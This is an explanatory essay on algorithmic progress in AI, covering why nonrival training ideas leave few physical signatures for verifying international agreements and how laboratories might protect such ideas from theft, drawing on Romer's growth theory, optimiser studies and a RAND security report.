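# Nonrival ideas and the lack of physical signatures in AI software progress

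## Algorithms, training recipes and the verification of agreements

Software progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in what AI systems can do with a given amount of computation. Developers get it from better algorithms, training methods and ways of choosing data, and it adds to whatever they gain by buying more chips.

Governments and researchers have begun to discuss international agreements to limit AI development, and plans for verifying them tend to start from chips, which are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count. But software progress lets developers do more with each chip. If a method found this year lets a developer rebuild last year's best model with half the chips, a limit on chips becomes less restrictive even though nobody has broken it. An agreement might therefore also have to cover research on algorithms, and its members would then need a way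 to tell who is doing that research.

### What goes into a training run

Compute, data and algorithms account for most of what a modern AI system can do. Compute is the chips and the arithmetic they perform. Data is the text, code and images the system learns from. Algorithms determine what arithmetic the chips perform on the data.

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, chips run a batch of text through the function and compute the loss, which measures how far the predictions were from the real tokens. A rule called the optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The trained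 weights can be stored in a file, which takes up about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

Engineers count the computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common estimate of the total for a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six. A model with 7 billion weights and 6 trillion training tokens thus needs roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate has limits. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) warns that it can be inaccurate for designs in which some layers run less often than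 others.

The formula doesn't measure how well the developer uses the computation. That depends on the training recipe, the full set of choices about how to turn chips and data into a model: the architecture (how the function is laid out), the optimiser, the mixture of data, the schedule by which the corrections shrink over time, and the post-training steps that teach the model to follow instructions. Two runs can use the same number of FLOP and produce models of quite different ability.

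A single improvement to a recipe is an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines such insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The definition covers methods for training a model and for running a finished one. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public general knowledge, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

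Their examples cover architecture, optimisation and data. The transformer architecture relates the tokens of a passage to one another in parallel, where older designs processed them in sequence, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations at once. The optimiser Adam adapts the size of the correction separately for each weight. The data example is the set of cleaning rules behind C4, a large collection of web text. The insight is in these rules rather than the raw text, because the choice of which pages to discard materially affects what a model can do later.

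### The same score with half the compute

Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, published an example in March 2026. Its Olmo Hybrid model has 7 billion weights, the same number as its earlier transformer, Olmo 3, but replaces the layers that use a limited window of earlier text with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens. With the number of weights fixed, halving the tokens in the formula also halves the compute. Ai2 stated the gain in tokens, so the compute saving assumes that processing a token takes about the same compute in either model.

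A developer can also use the gain to train a better model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the accompanying paper, compares the two models after training each on 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 64.6 against 59.7 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, but slightly lower on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at 74.3 against 75.2.

Even people who have the code often disagree about the size of such gains. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and collaborators described in 2024, is an example. The standard optimiser, AdamW, calculates a correction for each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and corrects them together. Muon keeps a running average M of the recent gradients (the slopes that show which way the loss falls). This matrix can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon discards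 Σ and uses UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions cannot dominate the learning.

At the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the advantage faded as models grew. They added a term that keeps the weights from growing too large and a factor that adjusts the step to the shape of each matrix. The repaired rule fits on one line:

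new W = W − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · UVᵀ + λW)

W is the weight matrix, A and B are its dimensions, η is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the weights are shrunk. Models trained with this rule matched those trained with AdamW while using about 52% of the training FLOP.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, including Muon, with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. They concluded that many reported doublings in speed reflect a badly tuned AdamW. Changing a single setting in one widely copied small-model recipe doubled its speed. These findings do not flatly contradict the Moonshot result, because the 1.1 figure comes from runs with about eight times as much data per weight. The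 ranking can also depend on whether optimizers are compared by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a test on small models and a single accelerator, Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW led on language when measured by time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own matrix step.

Developers adopted Muon anyway. PyTorch, a widely used open-source AI library, lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that use it, along with Moonshot's Kimi K2, which uses a variant. Small gains also add up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But if specialists with full access can disagree over whether one method is worth a factor of 2 or 1.1, a foreign government that has never seen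 the code will struggle to tell how much software progress a rival has made.

### What verification is for

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some verification is unilateral, as when a state studies satellite images or runs intelligence operations. Cooperative verification needs the help of the state under scrutiny, which may open its sites, hand over records or accept monitoring devices.

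Verification lets members of an agreement detect breaches, which they must do before they can respond. It also deters cheating, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. And it reassures other members by giving a state that keeps its word a regular, official way to show it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the same purposes. Harack and colleagues tie reassurance to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint to a race but each fears being the only one to hold back. Restraint can last if each side sees the other's cheating soon enough to respond and both expect to go on dealing with each other.

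How much certainty the members of an agreement need depends on how badly a hidden breach could harm them. States did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had settled how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. No arrangement gives complete certainty, as US Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1988 about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues expect states to require a high degree of certainty for AI agreements because of AI's possible strategic value.

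### Declared and undeclared activity

Inspectors begin with declared activity, which is work that a party has reported, at sites and with equipment that it has listed. They can visit the sites, compare the records with what they find and ask about any differences. Undeclared activity is work that a party has not reported, whether or not the agreement allows it, so inspectors have no address to visit.

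A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks the capability, or that no team on its territory is doing a certain kind of research, it would have to account for every place where the capability or research might exist. A single counterexample would disprove such a claim, and not finding one is reassuring only to the extent that a counterexample would probably have been found if it existed.

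A short calculation makes the point. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival runs a secret programme at p, and suppose an inspection would find such a programme with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a secret programme falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the initial probability of a violation, p, is 20%. If the chance that an inspection would detect a violation, d, is 90%, a clean inspection lowers the suspicion to about 2%. If d is 10%, it lowers the suspicion only to about 18%. The value of finding nothing therefore depends almost entirely on d, which depends on the detectable traces the forbidden activity leaves.

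Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors cope with this problem in practice by anchoring their work on declarations, which are limited in number and contain concrete claims. Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies, and they can use any necessary input that exists in a known, finite quantity. If a country has 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000, a hidden project can use at most 5,000. Ideas have no such total, so nobody can subtract the known ones to find how many are missing.

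### Physical signatures and indirect traces

A physical signature is a measurable material, emission or facility that an activity produces and that an outside party can detect. Uranium enrichment and very large training runs both have one. Harack and colleagues note that the largest models take tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, along with correspondingly large amounts of energy and floor space. A satellite can photograph the buildings, but its images cannot show whether the machines inside are using the AdamW or Muon optimizer.

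An indirect trace is evidence of software progress that comes from its inputs, people or results rather than from the idea itself. Examples include a model that performs far better than its known compute would suggest, or a laboratory that hires specialists in a narrow field and then stops publishing on it. These traces need interpretation, because better data or chips that outsiders did not know about could explain the same strong model. They also vary by insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a subtle training trick may leave nothing for outsiders to notice, whereas the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was easy to spot and reverse-engineer.

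Two claims about algorithmic insights recur in arguments over AI agreements, and both need testing. The first is that these insights can be copied at almost no cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board contrasts chips, which states can control, with data and algorithms, which are "easily copied and shared". Muon's one-line rule is easy to copy, but the Moonshot engineers had to fix it and write new software to run it across many chips before they could use it at scale.

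The other claim is that producing algorithmic insights leaves no physical signature. The Stanford comparison of optimisers used hardware equivalent to about twelve H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, which no distant sensor would detect. But at ordinary efficiency, the same hardware would need more than a year for a single training run on the scale of Olmo Hybrid, so the claim may hold for finding an idea but not for proving that it works in a large model.

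## Why many users can share one algorithm without loss

When Zhipu AI trains a model with Muon, Moonshot AI can keep using Muon exactly as before. Economists call such a good nonrival because an additional user leaves no less of it for the others. A chip is rival because while one developer is using it for a training run, nobody else can use it.

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) builds a theory of economic growth on the difference between rival and nonrival goods. It also distinguishes rivalry from excludability. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, whereas excludability also depends on the law and on technical protection such as encryption. Together, the two properties define four kinds of good, and AI development has an example of each.

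| | Holder can keep others out | Holder cannot easily keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A chip in a locked data centre | A congested university cluster, open to every member |
| **Nonrival** | A secret training recipe | A published paper |

Every job on the congested cluster slows down the others, but the university has no rule for turning anyone away. Romer's example of such a good is a parking space at a shopping centre, where enforcing ownership would cost more than the space is worth. The university could make machine time excludable with quotas, but two jobs still could not use the same chip at full speed at the same time.

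Some goods are nonrival only up to a point. Romer (1990) gives the example of the right to swim laps in a pool in a companion paper, *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* A second swimmer barely affects the first, but eventually the pool fills up. A half-empty cluster can likewise take more users only until it is full. But any number of people can use the same design or formula without crowding each other out.

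Romer illustrates this with newspaper reports of industrial theft. A court had convicted two former Du Pont employees of extortion after they demanded $10 million to keep quiet about how the company made Lycra. General Electric was worried about copied drawings and formulas for turbine blades, whose design it valued at more than $200 million. Both companies could still have used their own know-how, but they stood to lose their advantage over competitors. Similarly, a laboratory whose secret recipe is stolen still has the files and can keep using them, whereas it can't use 5,000 chips after losing them.

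### The replication argument

Nonrivalry changes what happens when a producer expands. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, divides everything that goes into production into ideas and objects. Let A stand for the ideas and X for the full list of objects, meaning all the rival inputs: chips, buildings, electricity and the working time of skilled people. Output is then

Y = F(A, X)

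Suppose a laboratory wants to double the number of models it trains in a year. It can build a second data centre next door, with the same number of chips, the same power supply and equally skilled staff. If the copy is exact, it will produce as much as the original:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

A second team can use the existing recipe, so nobody has to discover it again. Doubling the rival inputs, such as staff, therefore doubles output without any new ideas. Economists call this constant returns to scale in those inputs.

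Now suppose that the laboratory also doubles its stock of ideas. As long as additional ideas are of any use, output rises above the doubled level:

F(2A, 2X) > F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

Doubling the ideas and the objects together therefore more than doubles output, which is what economists mean by increasing returns to scale.

In Romer's hard disk example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive. One factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) With a second factory and another 100 workers, the firm makes 4 million megabytes a year from the same design. If it had spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive instead, the two factories would make 6 million. The firm would have doubled every input, including the engineering hours, and tripled its output.

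Jones uses nonrivalry to explain how living standards can keep rising. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, since people don't have to divide ideas among themselves as they do machines.

### Nothing left over to pay for ideas

In a perfectly competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it would bring. A theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler shows what these payments add up to. Constant returns mean that, for any scale factor λ,

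F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and then setting λ to 1 gives

X · ∂F/∂X = F(A, X)

The left-hand side is the amount of each rival input times its marginal product, summed over all rival inputs, and it equals the whole output. If the laboratory pays for its chips, buildings and staff at their marginal products, it has nothing left to pay for ideas, although better ideas would also have raised output.

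Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips and 100 engineers has an output of A × √(chips × engineers), where A represents its ideas. With A at 1, it produces 1,000 units. One more chip would add about 0.05 units, and one more engineer about 5. If each input is paid its marginal product, the chips receive 500 units in total and the engineers receive the other 500. Paying the owner of the ideas on the same terms would take a further 1,000 units, bringing the total to twice what the laboratory produces.

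The economist Dietrich Vollrath, in a 2015 post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, lists three statements, of which only two can be true at once: output has constant returns to rival inputs, nonrival inputs receive some of the output, and rival inputs receive their full marginal product. Romer keeps constant returns and payment for ideas, so in his model rival inputs receive less than their marginal product. Another excerpt, in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), describes how the economists Boldrin and Levine drop payment for ideas instead. Romer objects that some nonrival ideas clearly do earn their owners money.

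An AI developer that charged only for the chips and electricity needed to run its model would never earn back what it spent on research. It has to charge more, and it can do so only while competitors cannot offer the same thing. Secrecy and patents can both hold competitors off for a while. Without them, someone else has to pay for the research, as governments do when they fund university science. Romer points out that even perfect patent protection doesn't restore ordinary competition, because a patent works by creating a monopoly. So a developer that finds an algorithm has a commercial reason to withhold it, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing.

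### Three laboratories with 10,000 chips each

Suppose laboratories A, B and C each have 10,000 chips and use the same recipe. Laboratory A can give 5,000 chips to B, or it can discover an insight that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality and tell the others. The table shows how many effective chips each laboratory has in each case, meaning the number it would need to do the same work with the old recipe.

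| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A gives B 5,000 chips | 5,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| A finds the insight and keeps it | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| A shares the insight with B | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| A shares it with B and C | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

If A gives chips to B, the total stays the same because B gains exactly what A loses. If A shares the insight instead, each laboratory that receives it gains 10,000 effective chips, and A still has its 20,000 effective chips. To help B as much by giving it chips, A would have to give up every chip it owned.

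A does lose something by sharing, because it has twice the effective compute of either competitor while it keeps the insight to itself and no lead once it has told both. Sharing a nonrival idea does not stop the sharer from using it, but it can end the profit or military advantage of being the only user, so a developer or a government can have good reason to guard such an idea.

An inspector counting hardware would find 30,000 chips in every row of the table, so a limit of 10,000 per laboratory would not prevent the doubling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

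The table assumes that the insight is worth the same to everyone. In practice, a laboratory might have to adapt the insight to its own systems before using it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that the size of some gains depends on the scale of the training run.

### Costly to find, sometimes secret and useless without chips

An idea that costs almost nothing to reuse can still be very expensive to find. Romer treats the design of a new product as a fixed cost that the firm pays once, however many units it makes. In his model, researchers produce designs using only their training and the existing stock of ideas. He says he leaves out equipment to keep the algebra simple.

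That simplification leaves out too much for AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate a new method, so restricting compute may also slow the search for better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore include experimental compute as an input in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of models of how AI could speed up AI research. They note that AI laboratories often set aside much of their compute for experiments, and that a shortage of it could hold back progress even if AI systems took over much of the researchers' work.

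Researchers who keep their results from one another may also pay for the same discovery more than once. Romer imagines two identical countries with no contact. Their engineers solve the same problems in the same order, and half of them could stop work without reducing what the world as a whole knows. If laboratories A, B and C each discovered the insight in secret, they would spend three research budgets on one idea.

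Nonrival ideas can also be secret. A secret recipe is as nonrival as a published one, because its owner could let any number of others use it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of the field's progress is shared among developers. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, release date and developer.

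Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Differences between developers were larger. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers in that figure, so it doesn't measure the value of secret algorithms alone. They also found large differences within companies. After adjusting for release date, a single developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Colleagues in one company can presumably share their secrets, so a good part of the variation must come from something other than a trick that a competitor could copy.

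A patent only partly excludes others from using an idea. In Romer's model, the holder of a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets, but cannot stop them from reading the patent and using what they learn to design something else.

An algorithm does nothing until someone runs it on chips. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, what an AI system can do depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A developer with the latest methods can therefore match GPT-2 with about 1/700 of the original compute, but still needs chips to train the model. Any number of laboratories can use the same algorithm at once, as long as each has its own chips.

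The best models still depend heavily on hardware. According to Mertens and colleagues, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models in their data. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Their data end in March 2025, so the exact shares may have changed since, and the main result rests on one test. A laboratory that knew every published method but had only a few hundred chips would still have been far from the frontier.

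Skilled people are rival as well. Romer contrasts a design, which can be photocopied for almost nothing, with the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first. A person can also be in only one place at a time. The Moonshot engineers who got Muon to work at scale produced a rule that everyone can use, but if a competitor hired them away, Moonshot would lose their skills.

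### How weights differ from a recipe

Weights are nonrival too. Two companies can run copies of the same 14-gigabyte file at the same time, as long as each has the hardware. Weights also fit Romer's alternative definition of a nonrival good well, since the first unit requires an expensive training run and later units are copies of the file that cost almost nothing.

A recipe can be used to make many models, while a copy of the weights provides only one. Training the model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and someone who obtains the file saves all of that compute once. Someone who learns an insight that halves training compute saves 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP on every run of that size, so after two runs the insight has saved as much as the file. On a run ten times as large, it saves ten times as much, if the method still works at that scale.

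The contrast is not perfectly sharp, because a developer can use a copied model as a teacher for its next one, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But weights are also easier to protect, since a company can keep them on a few secured servers, while a recipe is spread over code, documents, messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. Some insights can be explained in a brief conversation.

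### Unger's criticism

In *The Knowledge Economy* (2020), an essay in *American Affairs*, the philosopher and legal theorist Roberto Mangabeira Unger rejects Romer's account. He takes Romer and Jones to be saying that today's economy depends on ideas and earlier ones did not. He replies that every form of production has used ideas, and that nineteenth-century factories relied on the science of their time. He adds that production always needs more than ideas, because people have to apply them through machines and ways of organising labour.

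Romer and Jones could accept both points. Romer opens his paper with a century of growth in American output, and his first example is iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later coated onto videotape. Jones's examples include the Pythagorean theorem. They separate ideas from objects within each production process, in any century, and the X in F(A, X) stands for the machines and workers that Unger says they neglect. Unger is right that the formula shows little about how a firm organises them.

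Unger also attacks the assumption of constant returns, which he calls a convention that real factories often violate, since a bigger factory may be more or less efficient than a smaller one. But the replication argument is about a second factory identical to the first, so a company whose giant data centre works badly can build two of the old size instead. If the exact copy also produces less than the original, Romer would conclude that some rival input was missing from the list, perhaps an unusually good manager. No observation could then count against the principle, which Romer himself calls partly "a statement of faith". Unger is right that constant returns are not an established law, but nonrivalry doesn't depend on them, because two data centres could use Muon at the same time even if the second produced 10% less than the first.

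Unger also cites the record of growth. He argues that if ideas bring increasing returns, productivity should have accelerated as the economy came to depend on them more. In the United States, productivity grew quickly from 1947 to 1972 and more slowly afterwards, apart from a burst between 1994 and 2005. Jones suggests that ideas may be getting harder to find, which Unger regards as an excuse for a failed prediction.

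The criticism does hit Romer's original model, in which the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the research effort. Research effort has increased enormously, so growth should have exploded, and it hasn't. Jones made this objection himself in 1995. In his corrected version,

growth rate of A = θ × L / A^β

where L is the number of researchers, θ is their productivity and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If β is above zero, the number of researchers has to keep rising merely to hold growth steady, so slow growth is quite compatible with increasing returns. Jones also has measurements to support the correction. He cites work on semiconductors, crops and medicine in which the growth obtained per unit of research effort typically fell by about 5% a year. He concedes that nothing in the theory says why β should stay constant, so the model is better at explaining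 past growth than at forecasting it.

Unger is more persuasive on who gets to use new ideas. He describes advanced production as a fringe in every sector, closed to most firms and workers, and he blames schooling, the organisation of work and property law. Everyone could use a nonrival idea at once, but they would still need chips, trained staff and permission. The 60,000 effective chips in the example are therefore a maximum. How close the three laboratories come to it depends on how well A can keep its secret and how much work B and C must do to imitate it.

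## How far secrecy keeps an algorithm from others

A laboratory that finds a better training method can probably keep it from most competitors for a few months, but is much less likely to keep it from a determined foreign intelligence service for five years. The degree of excludability therefore depends on who wants the idea, how long the owner needs to keep it secret, and how much the owner will spend to do so. A secret method is still as nonrival as a published one.

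A company can physically guard its chips, but it protects a method mostly through secrecy, with some help from the law. Trade-secret law punishes people who take a secret improperly, but a competitor that works out the same method independently may use it freely. A patent would bar that competitor from using the method too, but the owner has to publish the method to get one, and would then struggle to prove that somebody was using it inside a closed data centre.

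Even an insight kept perfectly secret loses its value once someone else has the same idea or finds a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time until then the insight's shelf life, and they expect it to be only weeks for some insights and years for others.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

If laboratory A offers to sell B its method for halving training compute, B will want to know what it is paying for. But once A describes the method, B has it and no longer needs to pay, and if A refuses, B has to bid without knowing what it would be buying. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out this problem in 1962 in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, and it is now known as the disclosure paradox.

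Blind bidding works badly. Suppose the method would save B $50 million, but B thinks there is only a one in ten chance that A's claim is true. B should then offer at most $5 million. A knows the method works and turns the offer down, while anyone selling a worthless trick would accept.

Sellers can partly get around the paradox. A could train two models with the same compute, one by each method, and show B the scores. B would learn how large the gain was without learning how A got it, though B would have to trust A about the compute. A could also ask B to sign a contract before looking. But B has good reason to refuse, because its own researchers may already be working on the same method, and B might later be unable to prove that they found it first. The owner of a secret recipe would face a similar problem with an inspector, who would have to learn the recipe to check it.

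AI developers mostly avoid the problem by keeping the recipe secret and charging customers to use the finished model, usually through an API. An API lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers.

Arrow doubted that any legal protection could make information fully excludable. He argued that using information productively reveals at least part of it, and that employees spread it when they change firms. Both points apply well to AI. A company that sells access to a model reveals what its methods can achieve, and other firms are eager to hire its researchers.

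### Ninety-three days or a tenth of a second

A thief can copy the idea behind a model much faster than the model itself. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, while an algorithmic secret often fits into a few sentences. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

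The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A 10-kilobyte description of a method is 80,000 bits and takes 0.08 seconds. The table adds two cases in between. Its figure for the training code is based on 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

| What leaves the company | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
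|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| Weights of a 7-billion-weight model | 14 gigabytes | 31 hours | 2 minutes |
| Code for a complete training system | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Description of one method | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 0.00008 seconds |

A modern data centre could send the terabyte of weights in hours or less. But if a company limits the servers that hold the weights to sending out a megabit a second, it gains weeks in which to notice that something is wrong. The same limit can't protect the description of the algorithm, because the description is a hundred million times smaller than the weights.

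A ten-kilobyte description of an algorithm is only about 1,700 words of English, which a person could read aloud in 11 or 12 minutes. Restrictions on network traffic can't stop someone from passing it on in conversation. The recipient may need a good deal of other know-how to use it, but the algorithm's owner can't count on the recipient lacking that know-how.

Larger insights are harder to steal, because nobody can memorise 50,000 lines of code. But the valuable insights aren't reliably the large ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They conclude that companies lack a natural "size defense" and may not be able to rely on protecting a few obviously valuable insights.

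### What protection would take

The RAND team then worked out what a company would need to do to protect its insights from attackers of different strengths. They adapted an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights, using worksheets, a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and eight 45-minute interviews. Twenty specialists took part in the workshop exercise, half of them in person. The team also searched the literature on AI security and past thefts of intellectual property.

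In their gap analysis, the researchers compared the specialists' ratings of how feasible each kind of attack was and how well the defences would work. Where the two ratings were far apart, the proposed security level was too weak or stronger than necessary, and the researchers adjusted it.

The study collects informed opinion and doesn't count leaks. Most of the specialists it consulted came from security, and it lists only one under AI research. It is a better guide to how attackers operate than to which secrets are worth protecting, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly leave the companies to decide.

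The result is five security levels, each matched to an attacker with a certain number of people and a certain budget.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of networks and important computers |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
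| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments, monitoring of staff |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Shielded rooms, travel rules, review of publications |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, no remote work |

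The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice, and many AI developers may already meet them. The assurance is weaker at the higher levels, and a company at level 5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The levels are based on a catalogue of 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways an outsider could obtain an insight. They range from software flaws to weaknesses at suppliers. The researchers took 38 from the framework for weights and added six, mainly because people can communicate an idea in ways they can't communicate a file. For instance, a former employee may remember an idea, and a current one may talk about it.

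The specialists consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. It doesn't require a traitor, because researchers reveal information in casual conversation and conference talks, and technical controls can do little to prevent that. The specialists also thought several routes were open even to the weakest class of attacker, because those routes depend on the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

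### Fewer people who know

The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. A simple calculation shows why it helps. If n people know a secret and each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, a secret known to 10 people has a 90% chance of surviving the year. The chance falls to 37% for 100 people and below 1% for 500. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and ten secrets, and anyone who leaks gives away everything he or she knows. If every researcher knows all ten, all ten will almost certainly leak within a year. If each secret is known to a separate group of 50, each has about a 60% chance of surviving, and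 the laboratory would lose about four on average.

Real leaks aren't independent, and a spy would target the best-informed people first. Some people also need to know several secrets at once. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out this rule as particularly hard for AI research, where new work often combines ideas from different areas. If a company separates the person who understands the optimiser from the person who understands the data, it may never find a recipe that requires both kinds of knowledge.

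The specialists disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth having, though neither side denied that strong security would slow research or that the danger was real. Level 5 might require living quarters on site, and some of its facilities would take years to build and might need government help. A laboratory with a six-month lead could lose all of it while putting protections in place.

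### How methods have got out

The owner of an algorithm often publishes it. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and anyone could then build one. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also published a method for training a system on human judgements of its behaviour, which later became a standard way of making language models follow instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who obtained the core of this method before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. Publication gave everyone the same opportunity.

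Researchers who change jobs are harder to track. Toner told the senators that algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies, and between countries, in researchers' heads. She didn't estimate how often, and it's hard to see how anyone could. A researcher who joins a competitor may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, but still knows which experiments failed at the old job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so companies there can do little to stop researchers from joining one.

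Documented thefts of algorithmic secrets are rarer. Toner's clearest example is from 2023, when an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Her other recent example is an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. The hackers took four terabytes of data. Transferring that much at 1 megabit a second would take about a year, so the size of a file protects it only if someone has deliberately kept the connection slow.

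### The Ding case

In the best-known prosecution, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. He had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

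Politicians and journalists often call this a theft of AI secrets, which is accurate but broad. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the files covered: Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, the software that lets chips communicate, and software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. The list includes no model architecture, data mixture or training schedule. Some of the software might count as algorithmic insight under RAND's wide definition, because it makes training more efficient. But the case is mainly evidence that someone can steal the know-how for building a computing system, and only weak evidence about whether training recipes can be stolen.

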